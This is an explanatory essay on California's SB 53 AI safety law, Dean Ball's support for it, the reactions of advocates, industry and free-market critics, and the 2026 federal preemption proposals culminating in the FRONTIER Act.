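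Two months before Ball reviewed SB 53, the law professor Peter Salib wrote that Ball and other writers he admired already agreed that AI could cause disasters and that targeted laws were needed. In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, Salib (2025) complained that they still opposed the targeted laws on offer. He thought their criticisms, though not exactly wrong, would apply to any law, since every law has some vague terms and every regulator has limited resources. He also saw little chance that Congress would pass the better law they were waiting for.

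If Salib was right, Ball mainly had to become willing to accept an imperfect bill. That describes Ball in October 2024 better than in June of that year, when he was more optimistic about the risks. It also fits his later support for SB 53 even though it was a state law with a compute threshold.

The main evidence that Ball already held this view is his work with Kokotajlo. *We need to know what's happening with AI*, published in Transformer while Ball was working at the White House, already lists both men among the experts calling for more transparency. SB 53 is also close to what Ball had suggested on the October podcast, which was to keep the better ideas in SB 1047 and drop the rest. On this reading, Wiener moved toward Ball's position at least as much as the reverse.

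Ball says he has always wanted strong evidence before supporting regulation, and that the evidence changed. He told Wiblin that being 60% or 70% confident in a picture of the future was enough for some of his own investments, but not for laws that affect millions of people. His example was continual learning, the ability of an AI system to pick up new skills from experience. Developers might achieve it by giving a model a much longer working memory, which would change little about how to govern it, or by building models that constantly rewrite their own weights, which would create quite different risks. He did not want to write a law that assumed either outcome.

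Wiblin objected that a government that waits for clarity may act too late, and that lawmakers could learn from imperfect early rules and revise them. Ball replied that democratic governments are mostly meant to react. He made an exception for well-defined threats, such as quantum computers that could break existing encryption, and thought parts of biosecurity and cybersecurity were similar. Given this view, he could support SB 53, which leaves most technical decisions to companies, without regretting his opposition to SB 1047.

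He also said that California had lost little by waiting a year, because no catastrophe had happened that SB 1047 would have prevented. But a law against rare disasters will usually look unnecessary after one year, so this is weak evidence that he was right to oppose the bill.

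## How did AI safety advocates, industry and libertarian critics respond?

Most of the public argument over SB 53 was about the bill, and much of it never mentioned Ball. His support is not evidence that the bill will work, but it was useful to people who wanted to show that the bill was moderate, because he was an unlikely supporter. Project Liberty, for example, introduced him as "a key figure" in the push for a moratorium on state AI laws.

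### The bill's backers

The advocacy groups Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. They mainly argued that the bill required little that the big companies had not already promised. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said it "codifies the voluntary commitments made by major tech companies". Senator Scott Wiener's office added that a law would put the companies on a level footing. Without one, a company could easily drop a voluntary promise once a rival had dropped the same one.

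In a joint letter on August 7, Encode (2025) and its allies urged the Assembly's appropriations committee to support the July 17 version of SB 53. The legislature made its deepest cuts to the bill after that, so the letter does not show that all its signers liked the final law.

When Newsom signed the bill, Economic Security California Action promised in *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53, Demonstrating Government Action to Make AI Safe* (2025) that the law would "democratize access" to computing power. This overstates the law, which only sets up a group to plan a public computing cluster.

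In *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a contributor to LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI risk, called the law "a pretty great step" and hoped that later laws would build on it. Ball had worried in August that the sponsors would seek to go further. But Wiener told the San Francisco Public Press in November 2025 that he had no plans to update SB 53. He had also discussed the lessons of SB 1047 on a podcast with Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein, who both preferred federal rules to state ones (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener (2025), in *Scaling Laws*).

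### The case that SB 53 is too weak

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) made this case in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, which is about the law rather than Ball. ARI thought SB 53 was a good first step for a state, but pointed out that a company could comply by writing, in effect, that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it does not think they matter. If a company discovers a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already in use, SB 53 does not require it to reduce that risk.

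ARI also argued that California can amend its law every year, while Congress can take years to change a law even when everyone agrees that it should. A gap that is tolerable in a state law might therefore last a long time in a federal one. ARI wanted a federal agency to have the power to update the rules, set minimum standards and act quickly in an emergency. The same problem applies to the permanent disclosure rules in Ball's federal proposal.

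A little over five months after SB 53 took effect, Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, reported in *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) that Elon Musk's company xAI had published a "barebones framework" that described its precautions in cursory and general terms. He thought this was enough to comply, and that California had no realistic way to demand the detail that xAI's competitors usually provide. He still thought the law's light touch was good overall.

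So ARI was roughly right about how little a company can get away with publishing. The law is also a little unfair to candid companies. In February 2026 The Midas Project accused OpenAI of failing to follow its own framework, an accusation that would be hard to make against a company whose framework promises very little. But most of xAI's competitors have kept publishing detailed frameworks, perhaps because customers, employees or other governments expect it. If those competitors start trimming their frameworks, that will be a much worse sign for SB 53 than one thin document from xAI.

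The San Francisco Public Press investigated SB 53's whistleblower rules, again without mentioning Ball. It found that Wiener had made or accepted late cuts of dozens of lines from these protections between September 2 and September 5, 2025. Federal laws on aviation, cars and railways protect any employee or contractor who reports a safety hazard, and Newsom's working group had recommended similarly broad protection for AI. When the newspaper asked Wiener about the late changes, he said he could not recall the details.

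Sunny Gandhi of Encode defended the narrower version. He told the Public Press that if too many people had the protection, more of them might use it unfairly against companies, and that the labs had a legitimate interest in their trade secrets. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which had supported an early draft, was disappointed. She said an employee would now need "a crystal ball" to prove that a risk would cause a large enough disaster.

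Rosenberg overstated this. The statute protects a covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, so the employee does not have to prove the danger. But the newspaper was right that most people who work on AI are not covered employees, and that the new rules mostly do not cover smaller dangers. SB 53 also has no rule against making departing employees sign an agreement not to criticize the company or risk losing all their equity, a practice that William Saunders, formerly of OpenAI, described to the US Senate in 2024.

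Ball has reason to share some of these complaints, because in 2024 he and Daniel Kokotajlo asked for protection at least as broad as SB 1047's.

### Does Ball's support answer Salib?

In June 2025, before Wiener rewrote SB 53, Peter Salib complained that Ball, Rozenshtein and Frazier accept targeted AI rules in principle but oppose the actual bills. He was referring to SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act.

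Salib argued that those two bills were already good on the points the three critics cared about. The bills applied only to companies that spent more than $100 million on training, let each company choose its own precautions, and did not allow private lawsuits. He thought the critics would agree that the average AI bill was horrible, and argued that if so, they should expect whatever Congress eventually produced to be worse than the bills they were rejecting.

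Ball's support for SB 53 counters the charge that he would never accept a real bill. He backed a state law with a compute threshold he disliked, at a time when Congress was offering nothing comparable. His support does not show that he was right to oppose SB 1047. Salib liked the earlier bills because they would have required companies both to publish a plan and to act reasonably, while SB 53 requires only the plan. Ball praised the drafting of RAISE in August 2025, when it still included a duty to use appropriate safeguards, but he did not endorse the bill.

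Salib also objected to a proposal then before Congress to ban state AI laws for ten years and put nothing in their place. Ball later proposed a three-year ban with disclosure rules, which addresses much of this objection. Salib predicted that Congress would not act on AI safety soon, and by late November 2026 it had not passed a law on the subject.

### Companies and investors

In July 2025 Wiener wrote to Google, Meta, OpenAI and others to ask for their views on the bill. Most companies stayed neutral in public, according to Project Liberty, but Transformer reported that opponents were privately telling Wiener's office that SB 53 would create needless paperwork, expose trade secrets and add to a patchwork of state laws. A year earlier they had mostly attacked SB 1047's liability rules. "Some of these folks are just never going to be happy", Calvin said.

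Anthropic gave Wiener's office technical help and endorsed the bill in September. It would have preferred a federal law, but thought powerful AI would advance before Washington agreed on one. Meta called SB 53 a positive step toward balanced regulation, though that summer it had also launched a political action committee to oppose AI regulation in California.

On August 11 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, asked Newsom to treat a company as compliant with California's rules if it had signed the European Union's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. This would spare companies duplicate work, but the European code does not require them to publish their safety frameworks in full, which is the main thing SB 53 adds. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, called the company's stated interest in harmonized rules "very disingenuous",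 since it had never set out principles for federal regulation. He suspected it just wanted fewer bills. The final law granted a small part of OpenAI's request by letting the state accept an equivalent federal rule on incident reports.

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that had fought SB 1047, was more critical. Collin McCune, its head of government affairs, gave the law some credit for considering startups, but warned that it set a precedent for states to lead on AI and that startups could not afford to follow fifty sets of rules. SB 53 itself would cost most startups nothing, because they do not train models large enough for it to cover, so his warning is about the laws that might follow.

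These responses addressed the bill and were not judgments of Ball. He and the companies clearly shared a preference for one national rule.

### Free-market critics

Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, told the House Judiciary Committee that the Constitution makes the federal government alone responsible for matters that affect the country's economic and political stability, and leaves local concerns to the states. He argued that congressional inaction on a national issue is not an invitation for states to step in. On this view, SB 53's modesty hardly matters. Ball also wants national rules, but he thought the bill was worth passing partly because the federal government was offering so little leadership.

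Frazier also made a practical argument in Lawfare with Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. They argued that if a handful of states copied RAISE's requirement, at the time, for a yearly inspection by an outside auditor, an AI company might have to find a different auditor in each state and satisfy each one's standards. They counted RAISE as one of about 1,000 AI bills, and cited Ball and Rozenshtein's 2024 article on how a patchwork of state laws would affect American competition with China. They wrote before SB 53 took its final form, so their Lawfare article is not a reply to Ball's support for it. Their example also doesn't fit the enacted law, because the legislature removed the audit requirement.

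Thierer preferred a pause on AI regulation, which he proposed to a House working group on privacy in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. Ball's federal proposal also includes a "learning period", but it is narrower and paired with disclosure rules.

Brian Chau, who drafted the 2024 preemption bill with Ball and others, described SB 1047 in *From the New World* as a de facto ban on open research and publishing. This objection applies much less to SB 53, which lets a company release any model if it publishes the required documents.

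In "Be It Enacted", published in Hyperdimensional, Ball replied to people who want no AI safety law. He wrote that there was enough evidence that frontier models could meaningfully help with cyberattacks and synthetic biology. Nobody knew when or how badly this would go wrong, but he thought the risk "merits modest policy action". He accepted much of the free-market case against state AI laws. Even if the laws never contradicted each other, he thought their number would distract developers and eventually limit the technology. He also suspected that legislators were so eager to regulate AI because the courts and the Constitution had stopped them from regulating social media.

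### Replies to the federal offer

Bullock (2025) gave Ball's proposal its most careful public reply, about two months after SB 53 became law. In *AI Federalism*, he argued that Congress should override state laws slowly and one narrow category at a time. He took most of his evidence from older technologies. Cities regulated electricity first, states took over from 1907, and Congress stepped in only in 1935, after courts had struck down state rules on interstate sales. Even the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 overrode only state laws on rates, routes and services, and left the states to license pilots and zone airports, a division of labor that nobody could have worked out five years after the airplane was invented.

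Bullock called Ball's proposal "thoughtful" and said it defined the state laws it would block much better than any other public plan. He noted that its transparency rules were slightly stronger than those already in state law. He thought it struck roughly the right balance, though he declined to say whether the trade was good policy overall.

Bullock thought Ball's ban on state "mental health" laws was far too broad. Ball probably meant laws about AI therapy, such as the one in Illinois, but his wording would also block many harmless local laws. Bullock also thought three years might be too long, since ChatGPT had not existed three years earlier, and suggested two.

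Bullock wanted a federal ban on state laws to be only as broad as the federal rules, so that a national disclosure law would override state disclosure laws such as SB 53 and leave other state laws alone. Ball's plan went further and would also have blocked state laws on algorithmic pricing and discrimination, for which it had no federal replacement. People who care about those subjects have less reason to accept this part of the deal than any other.

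### New York and Illinois

The day after Newsom signed SB 53, Lima-Strong (2025) wrote in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* that the law could become a template for other states. New York was the first to use it as one. The RAISE Act, which its legislature had passed in June 2025, would have required appropriate safeguards against disasters and barred companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable risks. OpenAI and Leading the Future, a political action committee funded by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul to bring the act into line with SB 53. She offered legislators a draft that replaced their whole bill with language taken almost word for word from California's law.

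Hochul signed RAISE in December 2025 after negotiations over amendments. The San Francisco Public Press reported that the sponsors had kept their stronger provisions on accountability and liability, but that seems to overstate what survived. The amendments dropped the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, and Bullock found in 2026 that the transparency rules in New York and California were substantially identical. New York kept one advantage, in that its Department of Financial Services can write some further rules.

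Within three months of the signing, parts of the industry that had lobbied against SB 53 in California were using it as the moderate option in New York. Salib had predicted something like this. He thought one good law could not create a patchwork of state laws, and that other states would find it easier to copy it than to write their own.

The Illinois law lends support to both Salib's and Ball's arguments. It copies California's transparency rules but adds outside audits, the sort of expansion Ball had feared, though by 2026 he wanted outside checks himself. Bullock doubted that the Illinois version would work, since companies choose and pay their auditors and the law requires only "generally accepted" standards. He expected auditors to compete to be the least demanding.

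### Federal preemption in 2026

The Senate voted 99–1 in mid-2025 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump then tried to limit the states without Congress. In a December 2025 executive order, he told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue over state AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules could implicitly override laws like Colorado's AI Act. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center has argued throughout that neither the president nor the commission can override state laws alone, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Colorado replaced its law with a weaker one in May before any court had ruled on it, so the threat of a lawsuit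 may have been enough to prompt the change.

Congress came closer to the kind of bargain Ball had proposed. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it combined a three-year ban on state laws about developing AI models with federal rules on transparency, incident reports, whistleblowers and independent verification. One safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. More than 200 state legislators, including 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, asked Congress to remove the ban (Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026)).

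Bullock thought the draft had the best federal safety framework anyone had proposed, but that Congress should reject the draft as written. Its ban covered state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models, and he expected courts to read this broadly. The ban would almost certainly override a Texas law against building AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material, and might override many state laws on children's chatbots. He thought most of the AI safety community would support the bill or stay neutral if its sponsors limited the ban to laws like SB 53.

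The sponsors then narrowed it, and on July 23 they introduced the FRONTIER Act with two more members from each party (Representative Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The act would stop states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in only three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would also give the government the emergency power that ARI found missing from SB 53. The government could restrict a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, but would have to justify the order at a hearing if the developer asked for one (Representative Lori Trahan's office, 2026). Nat Purser, who had worried about the June draft, called the new bill "the strongest ai safety proposal to date" in a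 statement collected by Capitol Releases.

This is still the kind of trade Ball proposed, but its terms are closer to Bullock's. States would give up authority only over the subjects that the federal law covers, and companies would face audits as well as disclosure requirements. The word "new" may also leave SB 53 in place, much as "enact" seems to in Ball's proposal.

The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The Democrats won the House in the November midterms, and on November 19 Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which a state law would survive if it protected people more than the federal one. SB 53 would probably give way to a federal law with audits, but states could still go further. That would remove most of what the free-market side hoped to gain, because companies could again face different rules in different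 states.

Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute was more hopeful. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), he expected the new members of Congress to want heavy regulation, but any bill would have to survive a veto from a president who does not. He thought this left an opening for light federal rules.
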